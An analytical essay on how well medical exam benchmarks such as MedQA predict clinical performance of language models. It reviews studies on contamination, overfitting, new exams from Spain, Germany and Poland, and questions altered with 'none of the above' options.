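MedQA's question about the man with painful urination shows how an exam can lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the skill people think it measures. The question states that he had unprotected sex in Cancún, that his urine contains white blood cells and that the culture was negative, then lists four possible causes.

In a clinic, the man might say only that it hurts when he pees. The clinician would have to ask about sexual partners in a way that gets an honest answer, decide which urine tests to order, and think of the possible causes without a list. The clinician would then have to confirm the infection, treat it, and talk to him about his girlfriend. A model that knows what white cells and a negative culture suggest gets full marks even if it would never have asked about other partners, and it would also get full marks on a new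 question written in the same style.

Models seem to lose accuracy when they have to gather the facts. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, cites work by Johri and colleagues in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% in conversations with several turns.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate this problem from internal validity, which concerns whether a score is accurate for new questions from the same source. They treat test-set reuse as a threat to internal validity. A benchmark can have perfect internal validity and still not support a claim about clinical skill, which needs further assumptions and its own evidence.

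### Exam questions against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues looked for such evidence in the records of a large academic medical centre. For each MedQA question whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they searched for ten doctors' notes that mentioned that answer in the assessment and plan section. They then tested seven models on the questions and on the matching hospital cases, which had no answer options. Five were medical models from the top of a public leaderboard.

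The last column below doesn't appear in their paper. It follows from their other figures if every question counts equally.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases, when right on the matching question | Hospital cases, when wrong on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
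| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

Every model did worse on the hospital cases than on MedQA, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero. Llama 3, sixth of seven on MedQA, came first on the hospital cases. GPT-4's 28% on the hospital cases is hard to interpret because it often gave no answer, but leaving GPT-4 out only raises the correlation to about 0.1.

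A right answer on MedQA seems to predict success on the matching cases better than Alaa and colleagues conclude. They call it a poor predictor because accuracy after a right answer is only a little above the model's overall accuracy. The fairer comparison is with accuracy after a wrong answer, which is often much lower. JSL MedLlama got 49% of cases right when it had answered the matching question correctly and about 18% when it hadn't. So a model is more likely to apply a fact on a ward if it got that fact right on the exam, even though exam scores didn't identify the best of these models.

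The matching was also loose, because a drug can appear in a patient's plan for reasons unrelated to the exam question. Alaa and colleagues accept that a shared answer may be a poor measure of clinical similarity. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, and seven models are too few to support firm conclusions.

### What a correlation of 0.59 means

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models from 168 published studies that each tested at least three models. They compared the models' rankings on each clinical task with their rankings on 15 benchmarks. MedQA predicted the clinical results best, with an average Spearman's rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Its average correlation with the other medical question sets was 0.81.

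Part of the difference between 0.59 and 0.81 is a statistical artefact. The clinical tasks averaged only 3.6 models each, and Spearman's correlation tends to be low in such small groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a true correlation of 0.81 would average about 0.66 with three models and 0.69 with four. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, doesn't have this bias. It was 0.52 for clinical tasks and 0.66 for the other medical question sets, so a smaller gap remains.

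A Kendall's tau of 0.52 means that, ties aside, the model with the higher MedQA score did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs. That is good enough for drawing up a shortlist but not for making the final choice, since picking the higher scorer would be wrong about one time in four, and probably more often when the two scores are close. The 85 models ranged from small open models to GPT-4, and differences that wide are the easiest to detect.

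An exam score also can't be read as a clinical success rate just because the two are correlated across models. If every model scored 30 points lower with patients than on MedQA, the correlation would still be perfect.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of work:

| Kind of task | Tasks compared | Rank correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
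| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from clinical text | 13 | 0.28 |

Some of these "clinical" evaluations were exams. Two-thirds of the 702 used multiple-choice questions, and 16% came from board examinations. The correlation with MedQA was 0.76 for board examinations and 0.54 for written patient cases, so the correlation with work on real patients could be lower than 0.59. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate about 42% of the medical benchmark scores, and their studies predate most of today's reasoning models.

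A newer comparison, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), tested 31 models on harder clinical material, 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. It measured Safety (avoiding harm), Completeness (recommending everything the patient clearly needed) and Restraint (avoiding actions of doubtful value). MedQA scores correlated significantly only with Restraint (0.51).

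Restraint is the least reassuring of the three measures, because a model can score well on it by recommending very little. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest Restraint and the lowest Completeness, and omissions made up 77% of the severe errors across all models. But with so few models, a correlation with Safety or Completeness could have existed without reaching statistical significance.

### How far scores fall in practice

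The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review compares scores instead of rankings. It sorts 39 medical benchmarks into 21 tests of knowledge, 15 tests of practice and three hybrids. Leading models scored 84–90% on USMLE-style questions and 45–69% on the practice benchmarks. The review reports a gap of 39 to 45 points, but that compares the exam scores with only the lowest practice score. The gap is 15 to 21 points when the highest practice score is used.

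Even the smaller figure is hard to interpret, because the two groups of benchmarks used different tasks, models and scoring rules. The 45% comes from DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult cases from leading medical journals on which practising physicians averaged 20%, so a low score there reflects the difficulty of the cases more than the ability of the model. Another practice benchmark, HealthBench, is scored against lists of criteria written by physicians, so its 60% isn't a share of questions answered correctly. The reviewers report low certainty in comparisons across benchmarks, yet they conclude that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness. That conclusion may well be right, but these figures can't establish it.

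Keeping the cases the same and changing the test conditions is more informative. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues did this in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), using data from a randomised trial that Bean and colleagues published the same year. Given complete cases written by doctors, the models identified the patient's condition 95% of the time. People who used the models for help identified it 34% of the time, no better than people who had no model.

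Raman and colleagues broke the drop into steps. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the descriptions, and to 64% when they also had to converse with the model. The final drop, from 64% to 34%, depended on what users did with the advice. A better benchmark could include patients' wording and conversations, but it couldn't show whether people would follow the model's advice. By this estimate, improving the test would close only about half the gap. The size of each step depends on the order in which the conditions change, and Raman and colleagues warn that the numbers may not apply to other settings.

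### When competition widens the gap

An imperfect proxy does more harm once people compete on it. Suppose 100 models differ in their true exam accuracy, and an exam long enough to remove all luck identifies the best one. On average, the winner is 2.5 standard deviations above the typical model on the exam. If exam accuracy and clinical ability correlate at 0.6, the winner's expected clinical ability is only 1.5 standard deviations above the typical model's. Part of its lead came from abilities that help on the exam but not with patients, such as ruling out badly written options.

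This resembles the winner's curse, but a new exam would not reveal it. The winning model would do just as well on fresh questions from the same source, because its exam skill is real. Writing more questions, hiding the answers or limiting the number of attempts would not help either.

Developers can also widen the gap more than selection alone would. A team might spend a month training its model to choose between answer options, or to ask patients better follow-up questions. Only the first is likely to raise its MedQA score. If the team keeps whatever raises that score, the model will improve mainly at exams, and the correlation between exam scores and clinical ability could fall.

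The leaderboard models that Alaa and colleagues tested fit this pattern. Four of the five beat Llama 3 on MedQA, by 3 to 21 points, but did worse than Llama 3 on the hospital cases, by 3 to 12 points. Contamination could produce the same result, since a model that had memorised MedQA answers would also do well only on the exam. Telling the two explanations apart would take a third test, with new exam questions, on which a model that had memorised answers would score lower but one that was good at exams would not.

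Kim and Yoon found no substantial clinical advantage for medically trained models over general ones of similar size. More recently, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer medical models and found that medical training improved results in almost every case. However, many of its tests were exam-style question sets, so this is weaker evidence about clinical work than about exams.

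### What exam scores still track

Defenders of exam benchmarks can accept most of this and still argue that the scores separate strong models from weak ones. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had some of the best exam scores of their time, also led Kim and Yoon's clinical estimates, often matching or exceeding doctors. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) says that exam benchmarks can provide an early signal, although researchers increasingly consider them insufficient for judging clinical readiness. A model that gets 40% on MedQA is a poor candidate for any clinical job that depends on medical knowledge, and an afternoon of testing can show this without a trial.

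Warner and colleagues' results partly support this reply. The team ranked models on 19 benchmarks with checkable answers, including MedQA, then ranked 12 of those models again on open-ended tasks. Eight of the 12 had been in the top 12 on the first list, and they took eight of the top nine places on the second. The broad division between stronger and weaker models largely held.

Among those eight, however, the rank correlation between the two lists is about −0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell from first place to eighth, while Baichuan M3, a medical model, rose from eighth to third. The open-ended ranking has its own weakness, because AI judges marked the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was one of the judges on almost every task, and OpenAI's models took the first two places.

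## Do scores fall on new exam questions?

The most direct test for overfitting is to give the same models an old public exam and a new one. The new exam should come from the same kind of source and be equally hard. People should take both exams too, because a fall among the models but not among the people would point to overfitting rather than harder questions. The four views of what inflates medical scores predict different results:

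| View | Scores on the new exam | Order of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Selection inflates scores | The winner falls by a point or two on a test of MedQA's length, or more after many rounds of tuning | Near-ties at the top change places |
| Reuse does little harm | No fall beyond any difference in difficulty | Almost unchanged |
| Exposure matters more | Models that learned test answers fall, and weaker ones have more to lose | Models with less exposure move up |
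| The exam is the wrong target | No fall, because the exam skill is real | Unchanged |

Scores that hold up would therefore count against selection and contamination, but not against exam practice or a wrong target.

### The Spanish exams of January 2026

Spain selects its trainee specialists through national multiple-choice exams, with separate ones for medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on the January 2026 exams, which had 839 valid questions in all. The configurations were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with two prompts. The best configuration got 94.8% right. On the medicine exam, the best score was 202 out of 203, while the average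 candidate got 65.3%.

The questions probably came too late for any of these models to have trained on them. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) lists the training cut-offs (the dates when the training data ends) of two slightly newer models: August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6. But García-Hidalgo and colleagues caution that these models could still have seen similar questions from earlier years.

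The team didn't give the models an older Spanish exam, so the study can't measure a fall in scores, but its results do limit how large one could be. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 96.1% and 99.5% on the medicine exam, depending on the configuration. Even if they had scored 100% on an equally hard older exam, the fall would be no more than about four points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 88–89%, it could be up to about 12 points.

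Changing the exam can also change scores substantially without any overfitting. The best score on the nursing exam was 90.9%, more than eight points below the best on the medicine exam. Some of the gap arose because the team supplied the images for the medicine exam but not for the nursing exam. A study comparing an old medicine exam with this nursing exam might have mistaken the gap for overfitting.

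Human results are a rough guide to how hard a question is for a model, although they are the usual way to check for differences in difficulty. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between the share of candidates who answered a question correctly and the share of the 12 configurations that did. On 147 questions, all 12 configurations were right but fewer than half the candidates were.

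The correlation is low partly because the models made so few mistakes. All 12 configurations were right on 668 of the 828 questions with complete data, which leaves little variation to compare. But a simulation that allowed for this, and assumed that the models found the same questions hard as people do but did better overall, gave a higher correlation of 0.63. Two exams that are equally hard for people may therefore not be equally hard for models.

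### German exams before and after the training cut-off

The German study controls better for difficulty. Cirkel and colleagues tested 13 models on 7,485 questions from the first and second German medical licensing exams, which students take after their second and fifth years. The questions came from 24 exams held between 2019 and 2024. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 99.3% on the first exam and 98.4% on the second. On the questions without images, students averaged 71% and 75%.

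These questions are much less exposed than MedQA's. The German exam authority supplied them directly, and students normally see them only through paid preparation services. By contrast, Cirkel and colleagues cite a finding that 99.21% of MedQA's test questions share runs of eight words with Dolma, an open collection of training text. Runs that short can be ordinary medical phrases, so this doesn't mean that nearly all of MedQA is in Dolma.

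Three of the models had training data that ended between the spring and autumn exams of 2024. They could have seen the spring questions but not the autumn ones, so memorisation should have made them do worse in autumn. On the first exam they fell by less than a point. On the second they fell further, but so did models whose training data ended after both exams:

| Model | Training data ends | Change from spring to autumn 2024, second exam (points) |
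|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | June 2024 | −1.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | June 2024 | −3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | August 2024 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | −2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | −2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −3.8 |

Scores fell by an average of 2.4 points for the first three models and 2.9 for the last three, probably just because the autumn exam was harder. If anything, a harder exam should lower weaker models' scores more, and the first three are weaker, so there is no sign of an extra loss from unseen questions.

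The test isn't very sensitive, though. For gpt-oss 120B on the second exam, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 0.1. That interval barely includes zero, although Cirkel and colleagues write that all six comfortably do.

More fundamentally, the paywall may have kept the spring questions out of the training data too. If so, the models could not have memorised the answers, and we can infer little from the result about MedQA, where the answers are public. The comparison also doesn't test selection, because developers are unlikely to have tuned their models on restricted German exams.

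Cirkel and colleagues also checked whether models did better on older exams, which have had longer to leak onto the web, and found no consistent pattern. The strongest correlation between exam date and score was −0.59, for GPT-5.4 on the first exam. Chance alone would often produce one that strong among the 26 correlations from 13 models and two exams.

### Polish exams and recent patient cases

Poland's final exams for medical students are easier to find online. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, searched the web for questions from the autumn 2023 medical exam. Of the 194 pages they examined, 169 contained the exam question or an equivalent one, and 36 also contained the correct answer. They tested 21 models, whose scores on the English versions of the medical and dental exams were not consistently lower for the 2024–2026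 editions than for earlier ones.

This rules out a large effect more convincingly than a small one. If a model had learned the answers to 19% of an old exam, the share of pages with a correct answer, and would otherwise have scored 85%, its score would be about 2.8 points too high. Each English edition of the medical exam has only about 175 questions, so the standard error of a single score is almost as large as that effect. Lasik and colleagues point out that the same or similar questions recur from year to year, so a new edition isn't entirely new to a model that has seen the old ones.

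Studies of patient cases have found more consistent falls in scores. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their training cut-offs (or release dates, where the cut-off was unknown) than on the whole collection. The largest decrease was 3.99%. The whole collection includes the recent cases, so comparing older cases with newer ones would probably show a bigger difference.

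*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, fell nearly 10 points from a high of 45.0% on cases from before its cut-off. The scoring makes this fall look worse than it is, because a case counts as correct only if the model gets every question about it right, and cases have 4.7 questions on average. If errors on different questions are unrelated, a fall from 45% to 35.5% of cases corresponds to a fall from about 84% to 80% of questions.

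It's also unclear how much of this is contamination. New cases may be harder, or may involve treatments that didn't exist when the training data ended. Wang and colleagues tested doctors on 100 of the cases but didn't compare the doctors' scores on older and newer ones. The team also generated its questions from published case reports, so a model might have read an old report during training but couldn't have memorised the questions, which hadn't been written yet.

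*LiveClin* ranked nine models in the same order on cases from the first half of 2025, from July and from August. This is weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it seems, because all the scores changed by almost the same amount. Compared with the first half of the year, every model scored 1.3 or 1.4 points higher in July and 1.2 to 1.4 points lower in August. Chance differences between sets of cases would normally make the changes vary more from model to model.

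### GSM1k, a rewritten arithmetic test

The closest match to the ideal design comes from school arithmetic. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the public benchmark GSM8K. They matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers, then tested whether the two sets were comparable. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Two old models that could not have been trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

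Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Scores fell for almost every size of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models, but fell little or not at all for the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The team also tested some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, and many did substantially worse.

Choosing the top-scoring model once can't explain a fall of 8 points. GSM8K's test set is about as long as MedQA's, and the best of 100 models that all have a true accuracy of 75% would score only about 3 points above that. Exposure to the test questions explains part of the fall. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger falls on the new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

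One of the worst affected models, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, didn't fit this pattern, because it assigned the old problems a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that part of its training may have leaked information about the solutions. More generally, they suggest that developers may have overfitted by collecting training data similar to the benchmark, or by choosing checkpoints by their benchmark scores. If the second explanation is right, choosing checkpoints this way accounts for some of the drop in scores, but the study can't show how much.

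The leading models' scores may have held up on new questions because the models were strong, rather than because their training data contained no test problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company seems unlikely to have removed test problems from only its largest model's training data. Memorising test problems also adds less to a strong model's score.

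All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models solve school arithmetic problems easily. The 8-point fall is therefore a historical example of what can happen, not an estimate for today's medical models.

### MMLU-CF, a rebuilt MMLU

Scores fell much more on MMLU-CF, a replacement for MMLU built at Microsoft. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected new four-option questions from the web in 14 fields, including health, and kept 10,000 of them secret as a test set. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the new test.

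Most of that 14.6-point gap is not evidence of overfitting. The team deliberately chose harder questions, using GPT-4o's own ratings of difficulty, and had no human results to show how much harder they were. They then reworded each question and shuffled its options. In about half the questions, they also replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They reported the effect of these changes for three models:

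| Model | MMLU | New questions before changes | After rewording and shuffling | After replacing options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 79.8% | 77.9% | 73.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4% | 65.3% | 62.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1% | 63.8% | 61.8% | 57.1% |

GPT-4o's gap was already 8.2 points before the team changed any wording. Overfitting to MMLU may explain some of this, but so may harder questions or a different mix of subjects. Replacing options lowered its score by another 4.5 points, but this can make a question harder even for a model that has never seen it.

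The models ranked in broadly the same order on both tests, with GPT-4o first, but some that were close on MMLU were further apart on the new test. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and Meta's Llama-3-70B scored 82.3% and 82.0% on MMLU, but 63.7% and 68.9% on the new test. With 10,000 questions, a gap of 5.2 points is far too large to be due to chance. Qwen2-72B may have had more exposure to MMLU, or Llama-3-70B may have been better at the subjects that feature more heavily in the new test. Like GSM1k, this comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since all its models date from 2024 or earlier.

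### How large a drop is still possible

All the medical exam evidence is consistent with leading models scoring two or three points lower on new questions than on equally hard MedQA questions. A ten-point drop would be hard to reconcile with scores of at least 96% on a new Spanish medicine exam and at least 97% on restricted German ones, unless those exams are much easier for models than MedQA. Smaller models could drop further. For some of them, the confidence intervals on the German exams include drops of seven points or more, and drops of that size have occurred on GSM1k.

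Even a three-point drop on new questions would matter at the top of the MedQA ranking. A model reported at 96.5% would get only 93.5% of new ones right, so its error rate would be 6.5%, almost twice the 3.5% its score suggests. If scores fell by unequal amounts of one or two points, the top nine entries on the Vals AI leaderboard could also end up in almost any order.

No published study appears to have established whether MedQA scores fall on new questions. That would require writing new questions in the style of the US licensing exam and giving both the old and new sets to medical students and current models. With 1,273 new questions and 95% accuracy, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, small enough to detect a three-point fall but too large to measure a one-point fall reliably. To distinguish selection from exposure, the study would also need several versions of the same model,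 including some that the developer had tested on MedQA and rejected. If selection were the cause, the chosen version's score should fall further than the rejected versions' scores, even though all had trained on much the same text.

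## What lower scores on altered questions show

Writing a new exam is slow and expensive, so many researchers alter old questions instead. They keep the patient and the medical facts, change the options or the answer format, and test the same models on both versions. Scores usually fall, sometimes by more than 30 points. Some researchers conclude that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning, but the altered questions may be harder for anyone, or the models may depend on the multiple-choice format without having learned those particular questions.

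### Replacing the correct answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, with a prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

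All six models scored lower on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell least, from 92.6% to 83.8%, followed by OpenAI's o3-mini, from 95.6% to 79.4%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%, and the other three (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) fell by 26 to 37 points.

One MedQA question shows what the change does. It describes a three-week-old boy whose left forefoot turns inward but straightens when the doctor tickles the outer edge of the foot. The options for the next step are a foot brace, surgery to fuse the joints, surgery to release them, and reassurance. The answer is reassurance, because a foot this flexible usually corrects itself.

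The altered version replaces "Reassurance" with "None of the other answers", which changes the task but not the medicine. Someone who thought the foot would probably be fine could answer the original without knowing much about braces. In the altered version, that person has to be confident enough to reject the brace, which is a real treatment for clubfoot, a related condition. The question also asks for the "most appropriate" step, which in an exam normally means the best one listed. Choosing the brace would be an understandable mistake, and someone could make it without remembering the original question.

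Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions of a question, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. That assumes it's no harder to reject three wrong answers than to recognise one right one. They didn't test doctors or students on the altered questions, so they can't tell from their study whether that assumption is true.

### The change is hard for people too

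It probably isn't true. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer.

The bell-curve model that Recht and colleagues used for image recognition allows a rough comparison. On that scale, the change made the questions about 0.5 standard deviations harder for students. The last column below shows what each AI model would have scored if the questions had become harder for it by the same amount.

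| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Expected from the students' fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 83% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 65% |

The students took a different test, so these figures are only a guide. The extra difficulty seems enough to explain DeepSeek-R1's fall, but it would account for only about 16 of the 38 points Llama lost, so the rest of Llama's fall needs another explanation.

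Some altered questions also have no clear answer. Tam and colleagues cite a question about the name for an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. If "none of the above" replaces the correct answer, "a fetus", then "an embryo" becomes tempting because it is the stage just before. They tried to exclude such questions from their study of 28 models on MMLU, but used GPT-4o for most of the sorting. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on only 72.4% of a sample, so some ambiguous questions probably remained.

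### Moving and relabelling the options

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of altering the same questions. It tested 11 models on seven versions of each of 3,154 questions from MedQA, the six medical subjects of MMLU, and MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams.

One question asks which step most directly allows a beating heart muscle cell to relax, and the answer is the efflux of calcium ions. In the altered versions, the team moved that answer to position D, removed the option letters, replaced them with Roman numerals, asked for the three wrong options, put "None of the provided options" in place of the right one, or removed the options entirely. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on MedQA:

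| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 94.4% |
| Correct answer moved to D | 94.5% |
| Option letters removed | 93.1% |
| No options | 90.1% |
| Correct answer replaced by "none" | 72.4% |

Only about 21% of the correct answers in MedQA's test set were originally in position D. A model that had memorised the letters would have failed badly when the answers moved, but GPT-5-mini did not. It could still have memorised the text of the answers. Rewording the questions would be a better check for that, but Cocchieri and colleagues left it for future work. A small fall after rewording wouldn't prove memorisation, because rewording and shuffling also lowered scores slightly on MMLU-CF's new questions.

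Cocchieri and colleagues also calculated how often a model answered all seven versions of a question correctly. GPT-5-mini did so for 65.9% of the MedQA questions. This is far below 94.4%, partly because it can't be higher than the score on the hardest version, 72.4%. Without the "none" version, the figure rises to 81.9%.

Their results also suggest that Bedi and colleagues' small sample of 68 questions was not misleading, at least for Llama-3.3-70B. On 1,259 MedQA questions, the model's score fell from 83.1% to 41.7% when "none" replaced the correct answer, almost the same drop as on the 68 questions.

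### Why models avoid "none"

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models may answer multiple-choice questions by comparing the options and picking the least bad one. A model that does this will do well whenever the right answer is listed, but "none of the above" is hard to compare with three treatments because it makes no medical claim of its own.

Cocchieri and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they hid the question and showed GPT-5-mini only the four original options, it still chose the right MedQA answer 44.1% of the time. When they replaced the right answer with "none", it chose "none" 3.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Because the model had no question to read, little besides a general tendency to avoid "none" could explain the low rate.

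The wording of the option also affects scores. Tam and colleagues found that a small Llama model chose correctly 32.3% of the time when the option read "None of the above" but only 13.4% of the time when it read "Answer not found", a difference that memory of the original questions can't explain.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on altered questions from MMLU's training material. Its accuracy when "none" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions barely changed. The training apparently taught the model when to choose "none" without improving its knowledge of the subjects. The model also began to choose "none" too often, and its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was one of the wrong options.

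### Four changes to Polish exams

Lasik and colleagues altered 26,077 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. They used four changes:

- Where the options combined numbered statements, such as "1 and 2", the model had to list every true statement.
- Where an option said something like "answers A and B are correct", the team removed it and the model had to select all the right answers.
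- "None of the answers is correct" replaced the correct option.
- The model had to answer without any options.

The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, scored lower by an average, over the first three changes, of 28.4 points on the English versions of the exams and 31 points on the Polish ones.

The first change removes a shortcut. One question lists three statements about the complications of chemotherapy, and the options are "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A candidate who knows that statement 3 is false can rule out three options. The other two both include statement 2, so the candidate only has to judge statement 1. In the altered version, the candidate has to judge all three statements. Human scores would probably fall too, but the team didn't test people on the altered questions.

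After the third change, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 82.6% to 14.1% on the English version of the medical exam, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The same model still scored about 42% on MedQA after a similar change. One likely reason is that the MedQA studies let it reason in writing, while Lasik and colleagues usually allowed models to give only the answer.

When "none" became the correct answer on the Polish medical exam, the score of MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% instead of falling. Lasik and colleagues attribute this to overfitting towards that option, so the higher score doesn't mean that MediPhi reasoned better.

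Scores can change a lot even when the questions stay the same. The average score of another medical model, Meditron3-70B, rose from 16.8% to 55.8% on unaltered questions when the team simplified the instructions and restricted the output, a bigger change than Qwen's fall on the altered exams.

An AI model marked the open-ended questions, on which Qwen averaged 63.1%, and its verdicts sometimes differed from those of medical experts. Of 43 disputed answers that a physician reviewed, seven were valid under a different reading of the question, and the human experts had accepted all seven. The options in the original exam had made the intended reading clear. Marks lost this way may also contribute to the fall from 82.3% to 50.9% that Nananukul and Kejriwal found when they removed the options.

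### An organ that doesn't exist

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) used questions about a fictional organ instead of the original exam questions. A physician invented the organ, called the Glianorex, and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded this into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option questions about them. The team then tested a range of models that had not seen the textbooks.

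Nobody could know the answers, so scores should have been close to the 25% expected from guessing. Two physicians each got 27% on a sample of 100 questions, but the models averaged 63.8%.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with only the options, so the options contained many clues. Its written reasoning included the claim that highly specific answers are often correct in exams. The reasoning also relied on the assumption that the invented diseases would resemble real ones, which sometimes led to the right answer.

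Such clues could inflate an ordinary exam score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions and guesses the rest. It would score 85% by guessing at random, but about 93% if 64% of its guesses were right. The true effect on MedQA is probably smaller, because language models wrote the Glianorex questions and may have left clues that other language models can easily detect.

Skill at taking exams would work equally well on new questions, so it isn't benchmark overfitting. Griot and colleagues also tested Meerkat-7B, whose medical training consisted entirely of multiple-choice questions. It did better than the general model it came from on the English version of the test but not on the French one. Neither model could have studied the Glianorex, which suggests the gain came from exam practice.

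### Comparing a much-used test with a little-used one

To find evidence of overfitting, researchers need to make the same change to two tests, one that developers have used heavily and one they have hardly used. If scores fall only because the change makes questions harder, or because models tend to avoid choosing "none", they should fall by similar amounts on both tests. A larger fall on the heavily used test would suggest that its original scores were inflated. A model known not to have trained on that test could also serve as a comparison, as two old models did for GSM1k.

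In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct answers with "None of the other answers" in MMLU and in UNED-Access 2024, a set of 1,003 Spanish university entrance questions that had never been public. Sixteen models lost an average of 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private test. With both tests in English, 13 of the 16 lost a larger share on MMLU.

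Lasik and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison within medicine. The web search found many questions from the final medical exam, but no page with both a question and its answer for the specialist exams.

| Model | Much-used test, before and after | Little-used test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MMLU: 84% to 58% | UNED-Access: 85% to 69% |
| o3-mini | MMLU: 89% to 65% | UNED-Access: 92% to 77% |
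| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MMLU: 86% to 40% | UNED-Access: 87% to 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Final medical exam: 88% to 53% | Specialist exams: 74% to 39% |

The first three rows are the best evidence of overfitting in these studies, because each model began with almost the same score on both tests. But most of the fall in scores also occurred on questions the models could not have seen. Even if exposure explains the whole difference between the two averages, it accounts for only seven of the 57 percentage points.

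It may explain less than that, because the tests cover different subjects. Tam and colleagues found that the "none" change lowered models' scores by an average of 18% in college mathematics and 61% in human ageing, so a different mix of subjects could easily produce a gap of seven points. Some UNED-Access questions also have only three options, which leaves fewer wrong answers to reject.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues ran a second test for contamination by comparing losses in English and Spanish. They expected larger losses in each test's original language, because models are more likely to have seen that version. They report finding this pattern, but their averages show slightly smaller losses in the original language. The average loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On UNED-Access it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

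Memorisation might not even make the fall larger. A model that had memorised "reassurance" as the answer to the question about the baby's foot might correctly choose "none" because that answer was missing.

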